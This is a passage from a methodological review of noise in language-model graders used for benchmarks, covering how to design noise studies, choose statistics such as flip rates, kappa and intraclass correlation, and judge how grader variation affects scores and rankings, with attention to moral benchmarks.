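| Rewording | not reported | not reported | Zhu and Lazar found fewer "met" verdicts for human lines than for similar model-written ones |
| Order | no pairs of answers to swap; order of "yes" and "no" not reported | no pairs of answers to swap; order of "yes" and "no" not reported | Huang found order effects in models judging dilemmas, not in graders |

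## Designing a noise study before a benchmark is used

*MOREBENCH* is not the only paper that doesn't report repeated grading. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) audited papers that used language models to compare systems on general tasks and found that only about a fifth stated whether anyone had repeated the evaluation.

A noise study measures how much a grader's verdicts change while the answers stay the same. It needs only a sample of the benchmark's answers, so a team can run it before publishing any scores.

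### Running the study

1. Save a sample of answers from every model that the benchmark will compare, and make sure it includes close calls.
2. Write at least four grading prompts that ask for the same judgment in different words.
3. Grade every answer under every prompt at least twice, at the temperature the benchmark will use. If the grader compares pairs, do this in both orders.
4. Record every output, including refusals, empty replies and verdicts that the program cannot read.
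5. Have at least three people grade a subset independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts.

With 200 answers, four prompts and three runs, pointwise grading takes 2,400 calls. Comparing 200 pairs in both orders takes 4,800. Criterion grading with a 20-line rubric and one call per line would take 48,000, so a team might use fewer answers.

Close calls need deliberate sampling because a small random sample may contain few of them. A team can find them by grading each answer in a larger set five times and picking out those with split verdicts. It should then measure flip rates on new runs, since some of those answers will have split only by luck. It also has to weight the results by the share of close calls in the benchmark. Suppose close calls make up 10% of the benchmark but half of the sample, and verdicts flip 25% of the time on close calls and 2% of the time on the rest. The average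 flip rate is then 13.5% in the sample but 4.3% for the benchmark.

The prompts must be equivalent. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires them to have the same rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. One of Messing's own prompts for a multiple-choice test failed this requirement because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran on until the software cut them off. Messing excluded that prompt; counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

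Failed outputs can also distort a study when nobody notices them. Some of Anand's graders returned empty replies because they reasoned before answering and the token limit left room only for a score. As a result, one grader dropped out of the panel but still appeared in the reported design. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), Feng, Meng and colleagues report that 81.74% of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs on one benchmark were invalid. They count an invalid output as a separate kind of verdict, which keeps the failures visible without treating them as judgments about the answers.

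Repeated runs measure a grader's consistency only if the grader generates a new reply each time. When Anand first repeated the calls, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical because the service was returning stored replies, which would have made the graders look perfectly consistent. Response identifiers in the logs revealed the problem, so a team should save them and turn caching off.

### Choosing a statistic

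| Question | Statistic |
|---|---|
| How often does a verdict differ from the grader's usual one? | flip rate |
| Do two sets of yes-or-no verdicts agree more than chance would produce? | Cohen's kappa |
| Do numerical scores tell the answers apart consistently? | intraclass correlation |
| How far off could the benchmark's average be? | standard error of the mean |
| Does a prompt favour one model? | the gap between the models under each prompt |

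A team should calculate the flip rate twice, once across repeated runs of the same prompt and once across all the prompts together. If the rate is 3% within each prompt and 15% overall, changes in wording cause more flips than random sampling does.

As an earlier example showed, kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer meets a rubric line. The contrast can be even sharper between two runs of one grader. Suppose it decides twice whether each of 1,000 answers meets such a line:

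| | Second run: met | Second run: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First run: met | 949 | 25 |
| First run: not met | 25 | 1 |

The two runs agree on 950 of the 1,000 answers, or 95%. Each run returns "met" 97.4% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.974² + 0.026², or about 0.9494. Kappa is therefore (0.9500 − 0.9494)/(1 − 0.9494), or about 0.01. The first run marked 26 answers "not met", and the second run gave only one of them the same mark.

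Both figures are correct. The share of answers that pass is very stable, so this line adds little noise to a model's average. But the grader's "not met" verdicts are almost useless for identifying which answers fall short.

Kappa can also change a lot with a few answers when one verdict is rare. If ten of the 50 disagreements above became shared verdicts of "not met", agreement would rise by one point to 96%, but kappa would jump to 0.33. Real benchmarks can be this unbalanced. In the safety benchmark that Messing analysed, 94% of items counted as safe, and the graders' disagreements were concentrated in the other 6%. It is best to publish the four counts alongside kappa and to include enough answers that probably fail the line.

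### Intraclass correlation

Like the flip rate, kappa in its basic form ignores the size of a change, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores better. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that each answer always gets the same score, and an ICC near 0 means that the scores hardly tell the answers apart. What counts as error depends on the question. Take a grader that scores answers from 0 to 100, with these invented standard deviations:

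| Source of variation | Meaning | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Item | some answers score higher than others under every prompt | 20 |
| Run | the same answer and prompt get different scores on different runs | 10 |
| Item-by-prompt | a prompt raises some answers and lowers others | 8 |
| Prompt | a prompt raises or lowers every answer together | 2 |

For two runs of the same prompt, only the run variation counts as error. The item-by-prompt variation counts as part of the differences between answers, because the prompt affects each answer the same way both times. The ICC is (400 + 64)/(400 + 64 + 100), or 0.82. For two different prompts, all three other sources count as error, and the ICC falls to 400/568, or 0.70. A team that reran only one prompt would report 0.82.

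The ICC barely changes when a prompt shifts the scores of all the answers together. Without that shift, it would be 0.71 instead of 0.70, because moving all the scores together has little effect on how well they distinguish the answers. The ICC also depends on which answers are in the sample, as do the coefficients that Zhu criticised.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on brand recommendations by language models, points out that a single ICC cannot show whether a study needs more repeats, more models or both. Its remedy is generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the variance from each source of error separately. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the same method to human and model graders of a language exam. A "decision study" then uses the estimated variances to predict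 how much error would remain with a different number of raters or test items.

### The error in an average score

With $n$ answers, $W$ prompts and $R$ runs per prompt, the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nRW} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×prompt}}}{nW} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{W}$$

This is a simplified version of Messing's formula, for one grading model at one temperature. Each variance is divided by the number of independent draws that the average contains. There are $nRW$ separate runs, for instance, but only $W$ prompts. The standard error is the square root of the total. With the invented standard deviations above:

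| Design | Calls | Item | Run | Item-by-prompt | Prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 answers, 1 prompt, 1 run | 500 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.128 | 4.000 | 2.26 |
| 500 answers, 1 prompt, 5 runs | 2,500 | 0.800 | 0.040 | 0.128 | 4.000 | 2.23 |
| 500 answers, 4 prompts, 1 run each | 2,000 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.37 |
| 5,000 answers, 1 prompt, 1 run | 5,000 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 4.000 | 2.03 |

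Using five runs barely reduces the standard error, while using four prompts reduces it by about 40% with fewer calls. The prompt has the smallest standard deviation of the four sources of noise but contributes most of the error, because the other three average out over hundreds of answers.

Averaging repeated runs of the same prompt, or taking a majority vote over them, cannot remove the shift in grades caused by the prompt's wording, because every run contains it. Using several prompts helps because some will make the grading too generous and others too strict.

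Researchers usually calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √n. With one prompt, this leaves out the prompt's shift and gives 1.06 instead of 2.26. A nominal 95% interval based on it would contain the true average only about 64% of the time with 500 answers and 25% with 5,000, because more answers narrow the interval without removing the shift. Messing found the same pattern in general chatbot comparisons. Intervals from a single grader and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000.

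Using several prompts helps less when the prompt shift is small. If its standard deviation were 0.2 points instead of 2, four prompts would reduce the standard error only from 1.08 to 0.94. In Messing's safety data, prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while differences between the three grading models accounted for 43.8%. Running every combination of three prompts and three graders once halved the standard error at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight runs with the same graders reduced it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot in which every prompt and grader scores the same answers, then spending the budget on reducing the largest source of error.

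A pilot with four prompts gives only a rough estimate of the prompt shift. If the four averages have a standard deviation of 2 points and shifts follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.1 to 7.5 points. With eight prompts and the same observed standard deviation, the interval narrows to between 1.3 and 4.1 points. More answers or runs would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from having so few prompts.

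The formula also depends on what the team wants to claim. If the claim concerns only these 500 answers, the item term drops out, and the standard error for one prompt and one run is 2.08. If the team permanently adopts one official prompt, it could treat the shift as part of the benchmark's definition. Scores would then be comparable, but a team using an equivalent wording might get a different average.

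### Shifts that cancel and shifts that do not

Many benchmark users care more about the gap between two models than about either model's score. A shift that affects both models equally leaves the gap unchanged, provided the grader uses the same prompt for both. Suppose that model X averages 70 over all equivalent prompts and model Y averages 68:

| Effect of one prompt | Model X | Model Y | X minus Y |
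|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Adds 3 points to both | 73 | 71 | 2 |
| Adds 3 points to X only | 73 | 68 | 5 |
| Adds 3 points to Y only | 70 | 71 | −1 |

The score of model $m$ under prompt $w$ can be written as $\mu_m + P_w + I_{mw}$, where $\mu_m$ is the model's average over all prompts, $P_w$ is the shift that all models share and $I_{mw}$ is the extra effect on this model. Subtracting one model's score from the other's gives

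$$(\mu_X - \mu_Y) + (I_{Xw} - I_{Yw})$$

The shared shift is gone, but the model-specific effects remain. If these are independent and have variance $\sigma_I^2$, they add $2\sigma_I^2/W$ to the variance of the gap. If $\sigma_I$ is 1 point, they contribute a standard error of about 1.4 points with one prompt and 0.7 with four. This error does not depend on the number of answers, so adding dilemmas cannot reduce it. Anand derives the same result for different grading models instead of different prompts, using general benchmarks.

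A prompt could favour one model if, for example, its wording rewards long answers and that model writes longer ones. Answer order can also favour one model. Anand had graders compare several systems with a fixed baseline on general questions. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, but this advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and reached 25 points for one. Always putting the baseline second would therefore distort the gaps between systems as well as their win rates.

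Even a uniformly lenient grader can change the gap between two models' scores. Suppose it wrongly passes 10% of the rubric lines that an answer fails and makes no other mistakes. A model that truly meets 80% of the lines would score 82%, while one that meets 60% would score 64%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 18 because the weaker model has more failed lines for the grader to wrongly pass.

The simplest check is to calculate the gap separately for each prompt. Gaps of 2.1, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.9 points and gaps of 5, −1, 3 and 1 points both average 2 points, but the standard error from the choice of prompt is about 0.1 points in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

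### Separating wording from chance

With only a few runs per prompt, chance can look like an effect of wording. A grader that decided a rubric line by tossing a fair coin would, after two runs per prompt, have passed the same answer twice under some prompts, once under others and never under the rest. The pass rates would have a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points across prompts, even though wording had no effect.

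Feng, Meng and colleagues remove this inflation by checking how often separate runs of the same prompt agree. For yes-or-no verdicts, the correction amounts to

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{wording}} = s^2 - \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W} \frac{\hat{p}_w(1-\hat{p}_w)}{R-1}$$

Here $\hat{p}_w$ is the pass rate under prompt $w$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the pass rates between prompts. For the coin-tossing grader with two runs, both terms average 0.125, so the estimated effect of wording averages zero. The formula requires at least two runs per prompt, because a single run gives no information about chance variation.

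Feng, Meng and colleagues tested the method on more than a million verdicts from six graders on three general benchmarks. The graders saw every comparison in both answer orders under several prompts. The team measured each source of variation by how much it adds to the chance that two verdicts disagree when each verdict's prompt and answer order are picked at random. As a check, they gave Qwen identical prompts under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. The estimated effect was 4.1 percentage points of disagreement without the correction and −0.5 points with it.

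The correction also changed which grader looked more sensitive to wording. Qwen scored worse than Gemma 3 before the correction (2.5 points against 1.9) but better after it (0.5 against 1.8). This reversal is fairly secure for the 50 items in that test but less certain for other items, because the interval that allows for a different choice of items just includes zero.

When Feng, Meng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, disagreement between runs of the same prompt and order fell from 35.4% to 0.6%, but disagreement due to wording rose from 1.1 points to 5.4. Without the correction, the estimate for wording was 5.5 points at both temperatures, so the rise would have gone unnoticed. They found smaller increases in Gemma 4, and the results held for both models on 320 new items and with 24 new prompts.

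For example, suppose a one-token grader passes the bakery rubric's line about Luis 60% of the time under one phrasing and 40% under another. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 changes these rates to 98% and 2%. Two runs of the same phrasing now disagree 3% of the time instead of 48%, but runs under different phrasings disagree 97% of the time instead of 52%. A team that runs the noise study at one temperature and the benchmark at another could therefore badly misjudge the effect of wording.

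The rule for ties can matter as much as the temperature. Feng, Meng and colleagues also collected votes in groups of four, using two prompts in both orders. Lowering the temperature to 0 raised the share of Qwen's groups that split two against two from 19% to 39%. The change appeared to lower accuracy by 1.9 points when splits counted as abstentions, but to raise it by 8.0 points when a coin toss settled them. The uncertainty range included zero under either rule, but the comparison shows why a team should choose its tie rule before looking at the results.

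These findings may not carry over to moral answers or numerical scores. Feng, Meng and colleagues also leave to future work human checks of whether the prompts keep the same meaning.

### Tests that alter the answer

A grader may give consistent verdicts without responding to what an answer contains, so a noise study should include a few answers edited so that the verdict should change. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from the research organisation RAND that generates such edits. The software also paraphrases answers, changes their layout or length, and has the grader score identical copies.

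They tried it with four graders on harmful requests (FORTRESS and HarmBench), school essays (PERSUADE) and records of AI agents at work (AgentHarm). The table gives the average percentage of verdicts that matched the expected label on the first three:

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |
| Layout changed (three versions) | 72.5–82.5 | 50.0–61.7 | 35.0–52.5 |
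| Answer paraphrased | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Answer edited to reverse the label | 50.0 | 63.3 | not tested |

No grader did well throughout. Dev, Sloan and colleagues conclude that changes of layout do more harm than paraphrases, but the evidence is mixed. On the essays, the graders matched the expected score for only 37.5% of identical copies, so changes of layout may have contributed little to the low scores in that column. On FORTRESS, paraphrases did more harm. The figures also appear to measure agreement with a label, so a grader that gave the same wrong score every time would fail the identical-copy test.

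Each of these tests used about ten answers. If a grader gets six out of ten right, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 31% to 83%. For now, the software is therefore more useful for building tests than for drawing general conclusions about graders. People also need to check its edits. Reviewers accepted all the edited answers on the first three benchmarks but had to correct 14 of the 16 agent records that were supposed to break a rule.

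Paraphrasing a moral answer is risky. In the bakery answer, changing "own up himself" to "explain himself" could alter the moral content.

### Comparing the grader with people

Several human raters are better than one because when the grader disagrees with a single rater, either could be wrong. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) warns that human labels are imperfect, so closer agreement with them need not mean greater accuracy. Suppose a rater is right about 90% of yes-or-no verdicts. A perfect grader would agree with that rater 90% of the time, and an equally accurate grader whose mistakes were unrelated to the rater's would agree 82% of the time. A grader that made exactly the same mistakes as the rater would agree every time. The team should therefore report how often the raters agree with one another as well as with the grader. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate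 agreement precisely. With 100 verdicts and 80% agreement, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 percentage points either way.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, another RAND project, used expert scores to compare five ways of setting up a grader. They tested five models on school essays, responses to harmful requests, biology answers and records of agents ordering DNA. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better:

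| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one call | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Rubric split into weighted sub-criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| One call per rubric item | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

Putting the whole rubric in one call worked best overall. Grading each item in a separate call, the method closest to criterion grading, reduced the error on biology answers for the three smaller models but increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Rewriting the rubric for harmful requests more than quadrupled GPT-4.1's error, which is a reason to test any prompt intended as an improvement before treating it as equivalent to the original.

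Dev, Paskov and colleagues set the temperature to zero and ran each method once because they assumed the results would vary little. They calculated error bars by resampling the answers, which don't include noise between runs or the effect of rewording the prompt. The gap between 0.134 and 0.131 on the essays is too small to interpret. They compared GPT-4.1 with three nonexperts on the essays and three on the biology answers. In their most cautious analysis, GPT-4.1 was closer to the experts than the nonexperts were, by 3 percentage points on the essays and by 1.5 on biology, where the difference was not statistically significant.

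People can check only a small share of a benchmark's verdicts, so a team needs a way to choose which ones. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, calculate a risk score for each verdict by a panel of graders, without using correct labels. The score combines three warning signs: the panel is close to evenly split, a grader's confidence doesn't fit what the other graders' verdicts predict, and the verdict changes when the answer order or the rubric's wording does. Each sign becomes a percentile from 0 to 1, here $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and

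$$\text{risk} = 1 - \big[(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\big]^{1/3}$$

Percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 give a risk score of 0.79. A verdict near the top of the range on one sign gets a high risk score even if the other two are moderate. In one case, all the graders on a panel chose the same wrong answer, but their preferences were unusually sensitive to answer order, and the risk score was 0.97.

Ba and colleagues tested the score on five general benchmarks, from chatbot comparisons to multiple-choice questions. Two had no data on changed conditions, so the score used only the other two signs there. If one wrong and one right verdict are picked at random, the wrong one has the higher risk score about 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of four simpler measures. The gain is modest, but the score is useful for sorting items, since the panels were wrong on 27% of items on average and on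 15% of the half with the lowest risk.

In a moral benchmark, the score could help decide which verdicts to send to human raters, although a high score might reflect a real moral dispute instead of a mistake. The raters should also see a random sample of low-risk verdicts, because none of the three warning signs will appear if every grader confidently passes the line about the owner's reasons under every prompt and in every run.

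## What grader noise does to scores and rankings

A benchmark's average can barely move even when many verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a grader compares two models on 500 questions, and 100 outcomes change when it grades them again. If each change is worth half a win and is equally likely to favour either model, the average typically moves by 0.5 × √100/500, or 1 percentage point. With 20 questions and the same rate of change, 4 outcomes change and the average typically moves by 0.5 × √4/20, or 5 points.

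### A steady score over unsteady verdicts

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports a pattern very close to the 500-question example. The study took 500 coding and maths questions from Arena-Hard, a general benchmark of difficult requests, and saved one answer to each from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. GPT-4.1 compared the answers in both orders at temperature zero. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 over three unchanged runs, but an average of 21.2% of questions moved between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 changes favoured GPT-4.1 mini and 49 favoured o3-mini.

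Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of questions switched from one winner to the other. A rerun changed the outcome on 43% of the questions where the grader had shown no preference, but on only about 5% of those where its preference was strong. Yorke chose two models with nearly equal published scores, so a less evenly matched pair would probably produce fewer changes.

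Criterion grading can also produce some unstable verdicts while overall accuracy stays nearly constant. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports five passes by Jev, a decision model that outputs a probability of "met" for each rubric line. About 3% of its verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once, all of them with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Its accuracy varied by only about 0.4 points from pass to pass.

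Even when the average is steady, individual verdicts can be wrong or change between runs, which matters to anyone who uses them, for instance to flag unsafe answers or to train a model. One of Yorke's programming questions came with three worked examples, so Yorke could test both programs on them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed them all, but in May the grader gave a decisive win to the failing program. In a repeat run in August, the grader reversed its verdict.

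Yorke also changed the grader's instructions. The last column of the table subtracts the average rate of change between identical runs of the two versions being compared:

| Change to the default instructions | Change in score | Outcomes changed | Beyond unchanged reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
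| Ask for the verdict alone | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

The accuracy-first instructions set a different standard, so some of those changes may be correct, but the average alone would not have shown them. Asking for only the verdict made the grader much more repeatable, with 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun, but it also moved the score by four points and raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. That version also dropped several other instructions, so the missing explanation may not have caused the shift.

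### Ten models, four graders and ten runs

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) examined how such changes affect a whole ranking. Four graders judged saved answers from ten models, ten times each, at temperature zero and with the grader's version fixed. On two of the three general benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 requests) and AlpacaEval 2 (805), the grader compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. On the third, MT-Bench, it scored each answer alone.

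Ayyagari defines the flip rate differently, as the share of pairs of runs that disagree. For MT-Bench, it is how often the lead between two models on a question changed. The MT-Bench flip rates below cover only the first question of each two-part conversation, because the graders saw the follow-up questions without their context.

| Grader | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Average MT-Bench score |
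|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | 7.64 |

Gemini, the main grader, gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. For the other graders, this rate was between 34% and 40%, so the graders differed mainly in how many comparisons they judged inconsistently. Ayyagari did not turn caching off, so the true disagreement rates may be higher, and stored replies may explain some of Haiku's consistency.

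Noise in Gemini's grading barely affected how it ranked the models. No model went from beating the baseline to losing to it, and the top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs. Lower down, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and their order reversed in four of the ten runs.

The other graders produced less stable rankings. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs. Haiku changed hardly any verdicts, but its top five still differed in at least 36% of pairs because the models in fifth and sixth place had almost the same score. A low flip rate therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking when models' scores are close. In Yorke's study, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models in the three unchanged runs, because several neighbouring models scored within about two points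 of one another.

### Which neighbouring ranks can be told apart

Even if ten runs produce the same order, a different set of questions might not. Ayyagari tested each pair of neighbours in the ranking with a bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing a new benchmark:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the benchmark's 500, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for both models.
2. For each question drawn, pick one of the ten runs.
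3. Recalculate both scores and record whether the higher-ranked model still leads.
4. Repeat this 20,000 times.

A pair of models is inseparable if the higher-ranked one leads in fewer than 95% of the draws. Ten models form nine neighbouring pairs, and the table shows how many were inseparable on Arena-Hard. In the middle columns, only one source of chance varies at a time.

| Grader | Questions vary | Runs vary | Both vary |
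|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the number was four for Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 and two for Haiku. Grader noise alone leaves some pairs unresolved, but the limited set of questions already leaves most of those unresolved. A grader with no noise would still leave five to seven Arena-Hard pairs unresolved, so rerunning the grader would do little to separate them. The middle column for runs is relevant only if a team limits its claim to these exact questions. The counts also depend on the models, since a ranking of ten very unequal models would have fewer unresolved pairs of neighbours.

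To pass this test, the higher-ranked model must lead by about $1.645\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores across $n$ questions. If $s$ is 40 percentage points, the required lead is 2.9 points for 500 questions and 1.5 for 2,000. Ayyagari similarly treats Arena-Hard gaps below 3 points as unsupported.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently GPT-4o mini grades outputs in a benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector. The grader scored 200 samples per task ten times at temperature zero. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' question-answering scores range from 0.49 to 0.70, so models next to each other in the ranking are only about 0.006 apart on average.

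That comparison probably overstates how much the noise affects the published ranking. The intervals are about as wide as one would expect from a single run over 200 samples, and some of the benchmark's datasets are larger. The grader's scores are also only part of a model's result, which includes automatic measures that compare texts.

Dalerci and colleagues also calculated intervals that reflect the choice of test items. Depending on the task, only 2.6% to 18.4% of pairs of neighbouring models had intervals that did not overlap. Requiring no overlap is stricter than necessary, because models that answer the same questions tend to do well or badly on the same ones. This makes the gap between their scores more certain than it appears from their separate intervals. Ayyagari's test accounts for this by using the same draw of questions for both models.

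Small datasets contributed to the wide intervals in *MÖVE*. The benchmark gives every dataset equal weight, so a summarisation set with 40 samples counts as much as one with more than 800. In question answering, weighting by size would cut the number of models level with the leader from 16 to 4, but it would also reduce the influence of the sets written for public administration. The same trade-off applies to a moral benchmark that gives equal weight to a few small categories of dilemma.

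### When a different grader does the scoring

Changing the grader can move scores much more than rerunning the same one. When Dalerci and colleagues had three models grade the same 200 samples per metric, scores for a sample varied two to four times as much between graders as between runs of one grader. Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 for answers' faithfulness to their sources, while GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. GPT-4o mini required explicit support in the text, whereas the third model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted reasonable inferences.

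A shift like this can leave a ranking nearly unchanged if it affects every model about equally. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI research agents, two graders, Qwen and DeepSeek, judged the same 9,874 checklist items. They disagreed on 715 items, 648 of which Qwen passed and DeepSeek failed. Qwen's overall pass rate was about six percentage points higher. The rank correlation between the two graders was 0.9643, which for seven untied models means that exactly one pair of neighbours swapped places.

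Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests under 12 grading prompts. The choice of prompt moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points, and rewording that kept the same structure and framing moved it by up to 20.1. The models' rankings changed less. Their average Kendall's tau, a measure of how consistently two rankings order pairs of models, was 0.89, which means that two rankings disagreed on less than one of the 15 pairs on average.

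Ayyagari also tested 15 expected results, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro beating the cheaper Flash-Lite. Most came from how companies position their own models or from public leaderboards. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every grader that judged them. The seven failures had different causes:

- In three, the graders disagreed about which model was better.
- In two, the graders' usual verdicts agreed, but some reruns reversed the order.
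- In two, every grader consistently preferred the model that Ayyagari expected to lose.

Results of the last kind are not noise, and the expectation may have been wrong. The drop from 12 to 8 is also partly due to a strict standard, because one run out of 40 could make an ordering fail. When Ayyagari counted each grader's majority result instead, 10 of the 15 orderings held.

On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only grader to rank itself above Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude graders ranked Qwen higher. Gemini may favour its own answers, or graders may differ in how they penalise unfinished answers, since a limit on output length cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 put about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, but only about one on AlpacaEval 2, where few answers were cut off. This fits the second explanation, although the two benchmarks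 also contain different questions.

All four graders ran on one cloud platform, so their flip rates may differ elsewhere. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, which could have made it more or less stable. Ayyagari always showed the baseline's answer first, so any position bias remains in the win rates.

### Applying these results to moral benchmarks

A search found no study that regraded the saved answers behind a moral leaderboard, so applying these results to moral benchmarks is an inference. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a related safety benchmark, ran its grader three times on the same outputs from several models, and the scores varied little between runs compared with the gaps between models.

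The closest moral example, an undated blog post from riet-lab, is weaker evidence. It reports three runs in which twelve models extracted moral norms from articles and a language model graded the results. Ten of the twelve scored between 0.43 and 0.51, so neighbouring scores in that group were about 0.009 apart on average. The three runs measure the grader's noise only if the lab graded the same saved outputs each time.

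Random grading errors largely cancel out in a moral benchmark's overall score, but not in the score for a single scenario. Suppose two runs disagree on 5% of the rubric lines in a benchmark the size of *MOREBENCH*, with 1,000 scenarios and 23 equally weighted lines in each. If the 1,150 changed verdicts are independent and equally likely to go either way, the overall score typically moves by √1,150/23,000, or about 0.15 percentage points, while one changed line moves a single scenario's score by more than 4 points. If the gap between two models also had a standard deviation of 15 points across scenarios, the choice of scenarios would contribute a standard error of about 0.5 points, more than the grader's random noise.

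The 5% in this example comes from graders of general answers, and the rate for moral answers could be quite different. When Norman and colleagues moved from MT-Bench to the harder JudgeBench, three of 16 graders became at least 2.4 times as likely to change their verdict when the answers were swapped, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became less likely to. A larger benchmark also doesn't correct the bias of a grader that systematically passes cautious advice.

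### What a published moral score should state

The table lists what readers need to judge a moral score or ranking, with evidence for each item from general and safety benchmarks.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Grader model, version, temperature and reasoning setting | The same MT-Bench answers averaged 7.64 with one grader and 9.58 with another |
| Full prompt, and the rule for unreadable verdicts | Rewording moved rates of harmful responses by up to 20.1 points |
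| Number of runs, and whether each used the same saved answers | New answers mix the answering model's variation with the grader's |
| Order of answers, or of "yes" and "no", and the rule for ties | A fixed order leaves any position bias in the score |
| Interval for each score, and which sources of error it includes | An interval based on reruns alone omits the choice of dilemmas |
| Which ranks are separable | Up to seven of nine neighbouring pairs were not |

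Vaugrante and Hagendorff provide a further reason to name the grader: switching the grading model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points.

Ayyagari proposes that every published leaderboard entry use graders from at least two model families, with at least five runs per grader. Cost rises in proportion to the number of runs. Ayyagari's main experiment cost about $5,000, and Ayyagari argues that such sums are small compared with the cost of training the models, but acknowledges that five runs are a heavier burden for teams that spend most of their budget on grading.

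The cost of grading a moral benchmark depends heavily on the grader. At the prices from the *MOREBENCH* grader test, one run over the benchmark's full set of rubric lines for all 14 models would cost about $86 with GPT-oss-120b and $7,000 with GPT-5. Five runs would cost about $430 and $35,000, respectively.

Five runs are enough to reveal a noisy grader, but they give little information about any single question. If a model wins none of five runs on a question, its true chance of winning could still be as high as about 45%, by Ayyagari's estimate. Five runs also won't separate many neighbouring ranks when the number of questions is the main limit. A team that publishes only averages might do better to spend part of its budget for repeat runs on more dilemmas or on several equivalent prompts. Yorke recommends repeating every version of the instructions, because the proportion of results that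 changed between identical runs ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% across the eight versions tested.

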